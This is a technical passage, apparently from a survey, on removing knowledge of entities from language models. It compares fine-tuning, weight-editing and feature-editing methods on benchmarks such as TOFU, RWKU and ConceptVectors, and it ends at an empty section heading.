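Most of the interventions described so far work only while someone applies them. To remove an entity permanently, researchers usually *fine-tune* the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a small set of examples. They don't need to know which neurons or directions represent the entity. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used fine-tuning in *Who's Harry Potter?* to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books.

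### Replacing the particular with the generic

The simplest approach is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by penalising the model whenever it predicts the next word of the books correctly. But most correct predictions depend on knowing English rather than Harry Potter. If Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is", penalising "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would just make the model switch to "Hermione".

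Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model to predict different words. For each position in the books, they estimated what a model never trained on the books would have predicted. First, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and suggested a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The researchers made these substitutions in the text and recorded v_sub, the original model's scores for every possible next word.

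They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it continued even vague prompts with details from Harry Potter. Words that scored higher in this copy were probably specific to the books. If v_books stands for the copy's scores on the unaltered text, the generic scores are

v_generic = v_sub − α max(v_books − v_sub, 0)

with α set to 5. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, using the highest-scoring generic word as the correct answer at each position. The model therefore learned to continue a passage about Harry Potter roughly as if it were about a boy called Jon.

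Eldan and Russinovich say their goal is to make the model forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", not the name itself. The method assumes that a model can lose specific content and keep the generic content. The dictionary even keeps the genre, replacing "house-elves" with "magic servants". The second step is less selective, because it penalises any word that the books make more likely, including generic ones. In a published sample of the training data, the new target for "wands" in "They directed their wands" is "gaze", although wands are common in fantasy.

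The assumption is also easier to satisfy for Harry Potter than for most entities, because the books are full of invented names. Eldan and Russinovich expect non-fiction to be harder. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) explains how the idea would apply to a real person, Wilhelm Wattenbach. The model would learn to continue "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" the way it continues the same phrase with an obscure person's name.

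Fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for the original training. The researchers gave the model 300 prompts and had GPT-4 grade how much knowledge of the books each answer revealed. This *familiarity* score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The model's general ability barely changed. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. A few traces of the books remained, such as Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools.

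### How much the model still knew

Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested the published model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). It scored 77 percent below the original Llama 2 on the familiarity test. But a high score on this test requires using names and terms from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. The unlearned model did about as well as the original on trivia questions and better on short-answer questions.

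Lynch and colleagues also trained linear probes on the residual stream to choose between two answers to a question. For easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed what the model wrote and left much of its knowledge intact. Some easy questions can be guessed from their wording, so the evidence would be stronger with a control model that had never trained on the books.

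Fine-tuning the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, brought its familiarity score close to the original's. That could mean the model recovered its old knowledge, but it also learns about Harry Potter from the sentences themselves.

The model also lost some generic content. It became less familiar with the production of the Harry Potter films and with English mythology. The films are closely tied to the books, but mythology has mainly generic material in common with the books, which the method was supposed to leave alone.

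One user's experiment, described in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, shows that the forgetting was uneven. The model correctly defined a "muggle" as a non-magical person in the Harry Potter series, but named Terry Pratchett as the author. Pratchett is also a British fantasy writer, so the answer still fit the generic description of the author but gave the wrong name. This is only one answer, and models of this size make such mistakes even without unlearning.

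### From a list of facts to a whole entity

Forgetting a listed set of facts is different from forgetting everything about someone. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call the second task *entity-level unlearning*. Everything the model knows about the entity forms the *target set*, S_T. Nobody can list all of it for a real entity, so the remover trains on a *forget set*, S_F, which covers only part of it. If H is the unlearning method, E the test and θ the model's weights, then

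θ_new = H(θ, S_F)

score = E(θ_new, S_T)

In the easier task, the two sets are the same, so the method only has to remove the facts it trains on. In entity-level unlearning, it also has to remove facts about the entity that are missing from the list, without removing facts about neighbouring entities.

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) add in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* that the model should forget in two directions. It should not produce "Hogwarts" when given the name "Harry Potter", or "Harry Potter" when asked "Who defeated Voldemort?" Blocking only prompts that contain the name would prevent the first but might not prevent the second.

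*TOFU*, a 2024 benchmark for entity-level unlearning, uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all of them, so they know exactly what it has learned about each author. They then try to make the model forget some of these authors and test it on the remaining invented authors, who are the most similar to the forgotten ones, as well as on real authors and general facts about the world.

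TOFU's main measure of removal is *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model's answers and those of a model that never trained on the removed authors. A value near zero means that the answers clearly differ, while a high value means that the test found no clear difference. With only 20 questions about one author, the test can easily miss a difference, so a high value does not prove complete removal.

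*RWKU* uses 200 famous real people whom the model already knows from its original training. It tests knowledge of each person with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and prompts designed to get around the unlearning, for example through role play or another language. The score is the share of the correct answer that appears in the model's output. The benchmark also includes similar questions about closely related subjects and tests of general ability, covering reasoning, factual knowledge and fluency. RWKU is more realistic than TOFU, but it lacks a complete target set and a model that has never encountered the person.

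### Why deleting listed facts falls short

Ma and colleagues used TOFU's invented authors to compare an ideal forget set with a realistic one. The ideal set was the 20 questions and answers from which the model had learned about an author. For the realistic set, the model generated and answered 20 questions about the author, and the researchers kept the pairs it consistently judged correct.

The gap was largest for a method based on *negative preference optimisation* (NPO). Gradient ascent can keep lowering the probability of an answer without limit, which damages the model. NPO instead minimises

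(2/β) log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a constant. This loss flattens out as p approaches zero, so an answer that has already become unlikely has little further effect. Ma and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on general knowledge that the model should keep. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Forget set | Probability of the true answers | Forget quality | General ability |
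|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| The 20 original pairs | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 20 pairs from the model | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

With the realistic set, the model still gave the true answers a probability of about one half, and it lost more general ability.

The likely reason is that the self-generated questions missed much of what the model knew. Ma and colleagues scored how closely each set matched the target set in meaning. A set of 20 pairs scored 0.31, and a set of 40 scored 0.41, although generating it took 36 rounds of questioning instead of 6. When they replaced more of the pairs in a 20-pair set with original ones, most methods made the model forget the author more thoroughly. Larger sets also helped, but they usually reduced the model's general ability.

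Another method trained the model to answer "I don't know". The model's answers then shared almost no words with the true ones, but it still gave the true answers a probability of 0.35. As with the recognition signal, a model can refuse to answer questions about an entity and still have facts about it.

The unlisted facts mostly survived, which is weak evidence that models don't reach every fact about an author through one access point, like the Obama cell in Qwen. If they did, training could suppress all 20 listed answers by disabling that point, and the unlisted facts would be lost too. The result also fits the finding that different neurons matter for different facts about Michael Jordan. But training can also lower the probability of each listed answer separately, which would leave an existing access point intact. Ma and colleagues also found that unlearning damages knowledge from fine-tuning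 more easily than knowledge from the original training, so results for invented authors may not apply to real people like Einstein.

### Removing a fact and sparing its neighbours

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) is a finer-grained benchmark that tests the removal of single facts about real entities, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize. It checks whether the model can still produce other facts about the same entity, such as that Einstein was a physicist. It also tests whether the model produces the deleted fact when asked for it in reverse or through chains of two or three facts.

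Their method, NEDS, adds a second term to the NPO loss. For each deleted fact, it finds ten related facts and trains the model to keep answering them correctly:

L = L_forget + λ L_neighbours

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Removal is 1 minus the share of the correct answer the model reproduces, so 1 is complete removal. The last column is a similar overlap score for facts the model should keep.

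| Method | Direct question | Reversed question | Chain of facts | Other facts kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Instruction to refuse | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NEDS removed far more than NPO but kept fewer of the other facts. On Mistral 7B, however, NEDS did better on both measures, scoring 1.00 against NPO's 0.99 on direct questions and 0.84 against 0.72 on other facts. The score for other facts often rose above its starting level, probably because training changed how the models phrase their answers, so small differences in that score mean little.

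A fact may also remain in the model despite a removal score of 1.00. In a separate measurement on Llama, Dahal and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct answers fell only from 0.94 to 0.79 for deleted facts, and from 0.92 to 0.85 for facts to be kept.

NEDS did much worse at sparing neighbours on RWKU, where the task is to remove a whole person. The target score fell from 79.6 to 50.9, but the neighbour score also fell, from 90.7 to 57.7. NPO kept the neighbour score at 86.7 but lowered the target score only to 69.7. Dahal and colleagues attribute the damage to close entanglement between the neighbours and the target. But in this experiment, the examples to be kept came only from tests of general ability, so the training did not explicitly protect the neighbours.

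### Starting from only a name

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAGE, a method that needs only a person's name or a short description, because someone who asks to be forgotten should not have to submit a file of private facts. MAGE prompts the model about the person ten times and keeps the names and events that appear in at least a fifth of the answers. It then prompts the model about the person in connection with each of these, and links the results into a graph of what the model has memorized.

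The training questions come from walks through this graph. For Taylor Swift, one question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the model learns not to answer with her name. The answers to other questions are her neighbours in the graph, such as Ed Sheeran, and some versions of the training use these questions to keep the model from forgetting the neighbours.

Li and colleagues tested MAGE on eight people from RWKU, using Llama 2 7B. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.68 on questions about the targets and 0.69 on questions about neighbours. Unlearning with NPO and MAGE's questions lowered these scores to 0.33 and 0.40. NPO with questions generated by Ma and colleagues' method left both scores at 0.68. MAGE's graph made a large difference to forgetting, but scores on neighbours fell almost as much as scores on the targets. Gentler training with gradient ascent lowered the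 scores only to 0.54 and 0.64.

The training also damaged the model's knowledge well beyond neighbouring entities. With NPO and MAGE, the score on TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, fell from 0.41 to 0.17.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the training questions into true and false ones, then varied the share of true ones from 0 to 100 percent. Surprisingly, unlearning with gradient ascent worked about equally well at every proportion. If the training removed individual facts, the false questions should have been much less useful. The training may instead have made the model less likely to produce the person's name, which was the answer to every question. That would suppress the entity without erasing the facts stored about them.

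### Deducing a deleted fact

Even if a fact is completely gone, the model may still hold other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with an invented family. Suppose a model knows three facts:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

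Once someone deletes the first fact, the model no longer names Wyatt when asked about Camila's child. But we can still ask who her husband is, and then whose father he is. In the data, a husband's children are also his wife's, so the two remaining facts imply the deleted one. This rule doesn't always hold in real families, where Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

Wu and colleagues say that a fact is *deeply* unlearned only when nobody can deduce it from what the model retains. Here, it is enough to delete one of the two supporting facts along with the target. If U is the set of facts that a method removed, and U* is a smallest sufficient set (one from which nothing can be spared), then

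recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

There may be several such sets, and the measure uses the one that gives the highest recall. In this example, deleting only the target gives a recall of 1/2. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of all other facts that the model retains.

The full test has 100 invented people, 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten, because it can also be deduced from facts about siblings, aunts and uncles. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any of the four models. When recall was at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, so deleting a single fact made the model lose nearly a quarter of the unrelated ones.

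The Harry Potter method did worst, with an accuracy of 0.07 to 0.21. However, Wu and colleagues tested only the part that compares the model with a further-trained copy. Eldan and Russinovich had already found that part ineffective without the dictionary.

Removing an entity is difficult because deleted facts about it can be deduced from facts stored under other names. Deleting everything stored under Camila's name could leave "Wyatt's mother is Camila" stored under Wyatt's, from which one could deduce that Camila has a son named Wyatt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore proposes using a strong language model as an adversary that tries to recover deleted facts from related ones.

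### Cutting the supporting facts

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a way to choose which supporting facts to delete. In its example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents, Arthur and Molly.

The method, DUMIC, first asks the model for facts connected to Ron and follows them towards Ginny. It also decodes the vectors in the middle layers to find related entities that the model does not mention in its answer. A second language model then checks whether each path of facts implies the target. Finally, DUMIC selects a *minimum cut*, a set of facts whose removal breaks every path. It chooses the set in which the model has the least total confidence.

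Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. Each parent provides one path from Ron to Ginny, so hiding that Ron and Ginny are siblings requires removing a fact from each path. The minimum cut removes the facts with the lowest total confidence, which are the two about Ginny's parents (0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3).

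Wang and colleagues selected 100 facts from the Harry Potter books and compared three choices of what to delete. The table gives results with NPO. "Paths" measures, from 0 to 1, how thoroughly the supporting paths were broken. "Nearby" is the share of answers that stayed the same for questions about nearby facts.

| Facts deleted | Qwen3.5-27B: paths | Nearby | Gemma 4 31B: paths | Nearby |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
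| Targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke nearly as many paths as deleting every supporting fact, but it changed about twice as many nearby answers as deleting the targets alone. On Gemma, deleting every supporting fact ruined the model, and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided this and preserved nearby facts, but it left more paths intact and lowered the reasoning score from 0.81 to 0.71.

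The method became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for broken paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The method also can't cut paths that its search misses. The nearby score excludes the supporting facts themselves, so it leaves out some of the knowledge the model lost, including who Ginny's parents are.

### Why neighbours suffer

One explanation for the damage to neighbours is that they share representations with the target, as Einstein and Heisenberg share "physicist", so changing one affects the other. Dahal and colleagues express this as a bound. Let z_i be the model's vector for the target, z_j its vector for a neighbour, and Δθ the change in the weights. Under mild assumptions about smoothness,

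‖Δz_j‖ ≥ ‖Δz_i‖ − L ‖z_j − z_i‖ ‖Δθ‖

where L is a constant. If the two vectors are close enough, any update that moves the target's vector must also move the neighbour's. But a vector can move without losing the information that later layers read from it, so the bound does not prove that the neighbour's facts must suffer.

Some measurements fit this explanation. When Wu and colleagues deleted family facts with gradient ascent at high recall, the two larger models kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the other family facts. Dahal and colleagues found that after unlearning, the average answer probability was 0.75 for the facts whose vectors were most similar to those of deleted facts, and 0.85 for the least similar. They do not report either group's probability before unlearning, so part of the gap may have existed already.

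The other explanation for the damage is that the training objective is imprecise. Gradient ascent penalises words, and without examples of what to keep, nothing in the objective protects the model's other knowledge. This explains the collapse in TriviaQA scores better than shared representations do, because most trivia has little to do with the eight people removed. A comparison by Ma and colleagues also fits this explanation better. When they added training on general knowledge to gradient ascent, forget quality rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and the score on real authors, who were not in the added examples, rose from 0.55 to 0.66. If shared representations had caused all the damage, the model should not have improved on both at once.

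However, better examples of what the model should keep do not always help much. When Li and colleagues replaced general Wikipedia text with questions about the target's neighbours, the neighbours' score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58, and forgetting barely changed.

TOFU offers another argument that shared representations need not cause a model to forget a target's neighbours along with the target. Its comparison model learned about the other invented authors but never about the removed ones, so some set of weights represents the neighbours without the target, even if the neighbours share features with each other. It is still unknown whether fine-tuning can reach such weights from a model that has already learned about everyone.

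To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hold the amount of forgetting constant, since a method that removes less usually does less damage. Before unlearning, researchers would measure how much each neighbour's vectors and important neurons overlap with the target's. They would then remove the target using several objectives, some of which protect a sample of neighbouring facts, and test the model on neighbouring facts outside that sample.

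If shared representations are the main cause, the model should forget the neighbours with the most overlap more than the others under every objective, even after allowing for how well it knew them beforehand. If imprecise objectives are the main cause, the losses should shrink towards zero as the objective improves, even for neighbours with high overlap. Editing only selected weights could also show whether the damage comes from changing parts of the network that did not need to change.

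## Removing an entity by editing located weights or features

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, including many unrelated to the person or place it is meant to remove. If researchers knew which weights or features a model uses to represent Einstein, they could edit only those, which should do less damage to its knowledge of Heisenberg. This assumes that researchers can find the right weights or features, and that editing them works better than editing others.

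### Rewriting a fact in an MLP layer

Early methods changed individual facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 and soon extended it to MEMIT, which can change thousands of facts at once. Both treat an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values, like the Hebbian memory in the first section. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of a name. The layer's output matrix W turns the key into a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Rome instead of Seattle, ROME computes a value that would produce "Rome" and changes W so that the Space Needle's key returns it.

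MEMIT finds its change to W by solving a least-squares problem, which Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, set out. Let k be the key, r the difference between the wanted value and the current one, and C a matrix that records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. For one fact in one layer, the change is

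Δ = r kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹

The formula also predicts what happens to neighbours. If a neighbour has the key k′, the layer's output for that neighbour moves in the same direction r. The size of this move, relative to the move for the target, is

(kᵀ C⁻¹ k′) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

Suppose the keys for Einstein and Heisenberg share three features and have one specific component each, like the vectors in the first section. If ordinary text uses all of these directions equally, the ratio is 3/4, so an edit to Einstein changes Heisenberg's output 75 percent as much as Einstein's. If text uses the shared directions ten times as heavily as the specific ones, the ratio is 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent. MEMIT therefore concentrates the edit on the parts of Einstein's key that are rare in ordinary text, without anyone having to identify them first.

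### Does the location of a fact matter?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to a name, then checked which internal values brought the answer back when restored. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring early and middle MLP layers had the largest effect, so their method, ROME, edits layer 6 of GPT-J.

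In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing also works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to overwrite each one at several different layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should succeed more often where the tracing effect for that fact is large. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

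ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. It scored above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The score also measures how well a new, false answer takes over, and an edit can make "Rome" the model's answer without deleting "Seattle". But tracing also explained little in the other tasks Hase and colleagues tried, including erasing facts. Even in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

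*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the problem is the method of locating facts. Causal tracing finds the parts with the most effect on the output, which can include parts that only extract a fact after the model has looked it up. Editing those parts leaves the fact in the residual stream, where another route may extract it. The researchers instead propose editing the MLP layers that perform the lookup. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose these layers by following the Google DeepMind study of Pythia, after reproducing one of its main results in three models.

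This dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that if researchers use one locating method to define the correct weights, they can only measure how far other methods agree with it. The paper therefore chooses which weights will hold certain knowledge before training the model on it. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes those weights. Knowledge planted this way may be stored more neatly than knowledge a model acquires naturally, so a method that passes this test could still change the wrong weights in an ordinary model.

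### Seventy prompts about one person

To remove a whole person, an editor has to remove many facts at once. Han and colleagues first traced 100 people from the RWKU benchmark to find where Llama 3 models store such knowledge. MLP layers in the middle of the network had the largest effect at the last token of the name, while attention mattered more near the end of the prompt. This agrees with earlier work on factual recall, although the results of Hase and colleagues suggest that such tracing is little help in choosing which layers to edit.

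*Consistency-aware editing* (CAE) first turns Wikidata facts about a person into prompts and paraphrases. For each prompt, it finds a vector δ that, when added to the residual stream at the end of the person's name, makes the model answer that it doesn't know. It then changes the MLP weights so that the layers add these vectors themselves.

If each δ is found separately, they can conflict. For example, "Jackie Chan was born in" and "Jackie Chan starred in" produce identical vectors at "Chan", because attention in these models uses only earlier tokens. The MLP therefore receives the same key for both prompts and can return only one value. When the prompts call for different changes, the least-squares solution gives at most their average. Two changes of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length 0.71, and two opposite changes average to zero, which would leave both facts in place.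 Prompts with other words before the name have slightly different keys, but the conflict is similar.

CAE therefore adds a penalty that pulls the edited vectors for all the prompts together:

λ ‖(h_j + δ_j) − m_j‖²

Here h_j is the original vector for prompt j, m_j is the average edited vector for the prompts before it, and λ is 0.05. CAE also discards redundant prompts, and about 70 per person were enough. Values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 gave similar results, but the comparison did not include zero, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes beyond the choice of prompts.

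The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people. EMMET is another editing method related to MEMIT, and the last column is the TriviaQA score.

| Method | Target | Neighbours | General trivia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning with NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 52.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |

CAE and NPO damaged neighbours almost equally, but CAE removed more about the target and hardly affected general trivia. At least some of the damage from fine-tuning is therefore avoidable. Among the three editing methods, however, those that removed more about the target always damaged neighbours more. In a separate comparison on ten people, CAE lowered the target score to 12.9 but also lowered the neighbour score from 87.6 to 53.5.

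In a test that removed five people from a model one after another, the damage to the model's knowledge of other people was uneven. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the model's score on Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, as one would expect if the two actors share features. But removing Chan then lowered the score on someone listed as Warren (presumably the investor Warren Buffett) from 0.76 to 0.26. Shared features are a poor explanation for this larger drop, since Buffett has little in common with a martial arts actor.

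CAE mostly removes the model's access to knowledge about a person through their name. After the edit, the model's remaining score was about 0.09 on simple questions, but about 0.30 on multiple-choice questions and on reversed questions, which give facts about the person and ask for the name. Han and colleagues also report that the method does worse when a question refers to the person without naming them. The edit acts at the last token of the name, so a question that describes the person instead can avoid it.

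### Changed weights or changed answers

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning alters the weights that hold a concept or only the model's answers. They examined the vector that each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream and listed the words it promotes most. For neuron 10513 in layer 20 of the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the list includes "Harry", "Hog", "Vol", "wand" and "magic". They call a vector with such a clear theme a *concept vector*.

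Llama 2 7B has 352,256 of these vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30 percent with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate the word lists of the rest, and checked the highest-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the noise changed answers about its own concept much more than answers about other concepts. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains 285 vectors from Llama 2 and OLMo-7B.

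Most of the entity cells in Qwen are in early layers and respond to a name, whereas concept vectors are in middle and upper layers and the words they promote include generic ones such as "magic". Concept vectors seem more like information a model has retrieved about an entity than like an identifier for it. The sample is also selective, because the search kept only concepts with a clear vector. In Llama 2, fewer than 7 percent of the concepts are people.

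The table shows results for Llama 2. "Words kept" measures the overlap between the vector's top 200 words before and after unlearning. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones. In every column, 1 means no change.

| Method | Words kept | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent with a general-text penalty | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
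| NPO with a similar penalty | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Damage to the concept vector alone | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning changed the answers a great deal but left the concept vectors almost untouched, even when Hong and colleagues allowed it to change only the MLP matrices that contain these vectors. They conclude that fine-tuning suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it, but acknowledge that it may have erased knowledge from parts of the model that the benchmark doesn't cover.

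Damaging one vector, less than 0.001 percent of the model's weights, greatly changed answers about the target concept, but in this table it changed answers about other concepts nearly as much. The measure counts word overlap, so a correct answer in different words also counts as changed. The intervention looked more selective in a test on ten concepts with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Some settings kept scores for answers about other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8 while holding scores for answers about the target below 0.05.

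The jailbreak results also suggest that fine-tuning hides a concept by making its neurons less active. On questions about the ten concepts, the neurons' average activation fell from 2.50 to 1.42 after one kind of fine-tuning. A jailbreak raised it to 2.16, which Hong and colleagues interpret as bypassing the unlearning. But the same jailbreak raised activation in the original model from 2.50 to 3.58, so it may strengthen these neurons' activation even without prior unlearning. Under either interpretation, fine-tuning had reduced access to the vectors' content without removing it.

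### Cutting features out of neurons

If one neuron's vector contributes to several concepts, damaging the whole vector harms all of them. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method meant to remove only the unwanted part. An MLP layer's output is a sum of its neurons' vectors, so an SAE trained on those outputs can also break each vector into features. The researchers look for features that promote words about the concept and find the neurons whose vectors contain them most strongly. They then change those features, rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

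PISCES does more than delete the features. If m is the feature's highest strength in any neuron, the method sets it to

−μm

where the researchers chose μ from values between 4 and 50. The edited neurons therefore write strongly against the concept, much as a negative multiplier did in the tests on entity cells. Unlike those tests, PISCES changes the weights permanently.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, Ireland, golf and uranium. They also trained each edited model further on text about the concept, after removing sentences that might answer the test questions. If the model's answers improve anyway, it probably still had the knowledge. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. "Similar topics" are ones such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. RMU is a fine-tuning method that pushes the model's vectors for the concept in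 a random direction.

| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | Concept after further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | 14 | 84 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 22 | 77 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 2B: MEMIT | 16 | 38 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | 8 | 88 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 8 | 87 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MEMIT | 25 | 59 | 101 |

On Llama, PISCES was no better than RMU at sparing similar topics, since the difference was well within the margin of error. Less of the removed knowledge came back with PISCES, although about half to two-thirds of the original accuracy still returned. General knowledge fell by 3 percent on Gemma and less than 1 percent on Llama. MEMIT damaged neighbours much more here than in the tests on people, perhaps because removing a topic such as golf takes many more separate edits than removing a person.

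With golf removed, the edited Gemma answered a question about where the ball must be sunk by describing the pocket of a pool table. With Ireland removed, it answered a question about the country's best-selling rock band with the Beatles and the UK. The model seems to have kept the general ideas of a ball game and a rock band but lost the particular case. However, the questions mention a ball and a rock band, so these answers don't prove that the features survived in its representation of golf or Ireland.

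Results also depended on whether the SAE had suitable features. The researchers found five for Harry Potter in Gemma, all specific to the series. After the edit, accuracy on Harry Potter fell to 4.5 percent of its original level and recovered to only 32 percent with further training. Accuracy on similar works also fell, to 79 percent. The five features may contain generic content such as "wizard", just as the Einstein latent in GPT-2 contains "scientist".

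For uranium, the SAE had only broader features, mostly about nuclear topics. Removing them left the model with 37 percent of its original accuracy on uranium and 92 percent on similar topics. So removing broad features does not always do much damage to related knowledge, at least when the model keeps some knowledge of the target. Removing a private individual would probably be more like removing uranium than Harry Potter, because SAEs rarely learn latents for people who appear in few texts.

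### Harry Potter and Prince Harry

PISCES edits only MLP layers, but the vectors a model stores for individual tokens also contain knowledge. The vector for "Hogwarts", for example, links it to Harry Potter before any layer has processed it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduces EMBER, a method for removing such information.

EMBER writes each token's vector as a sum of directions that it shares with a small number of other tokens, plus an error term. It selects directions that are common among tokens from text about the concept and rare among tokens from other text, and a language model checks that they match the concept. It then subtracts them:

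e_t ← e_t − δ Σ Y_i z_i

Here e_t is the token's vector, each z_i is a selected direction, Y_i is the strength of z_i in that token, and δ sets how much to subtract. For "Harry", the subtraction should remove what the token shares with "Hogwarts" and "wand" and keep the rest. After EMBER and an edit to the MLP weights, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but failed to say who the main character of Harry Potter is.

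Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts. EMBER alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept from 84 to 46 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on similar topics fell from 92 to 85 percent. Random changes of the same kind to the same tokens left accuracy on the concept at 77 percent, so the choice of direction mattered. EMBER edited at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama.

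The same experiments tested CRISP, an SAE method that fine-tunes a model to suppress latents that are active on text about the concept but not on neutral text. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered accuracy on open questions about the concept from 52 to 2 percent, but accuracy on similar topics also fell, from 82 to 42 percent. Choosing latents that are inactive on neutral text does little to protect similar topics, since a latent for fantasy novels would also qualify. With EMBER added, accuracy was 69 percent on similar topics and 10 percent on the concept. Adding EMBER may allow gentler changes to the MLP layers, because those changes no longer have to counteract what the tokens supply. The researchers chose all these settings using multiple-choice questions, so CRISP might do less damage with settings chosen for open questions.

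EMBER also reduced how much knowledge came back after further training on related text. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on the concept was then 76 percent with CRISP alone and 52 percent with CRISP and EMBER. The most durable combination reached 35 percent.

The main comparison omits PISCES because the method did poorly on multiple-choice questions. Suslik and Geva, who worked on PISCES, explain that it targets a model's written answers to open questions. A model edited with PISCES can therefore stop naming Draco Malfoy's father but still pick the right name from a list. This suggests that PISCES removes less knowledge than its low scores on open questions indicate.

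EMBER's edits affect other uses of the same words. After EMBER removed Valentine's Day, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The method may also have less to remove for people, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player, whereas "Hogwarts" hardly occurs outside Harry Potter.

### Turning a known person into an unknown one

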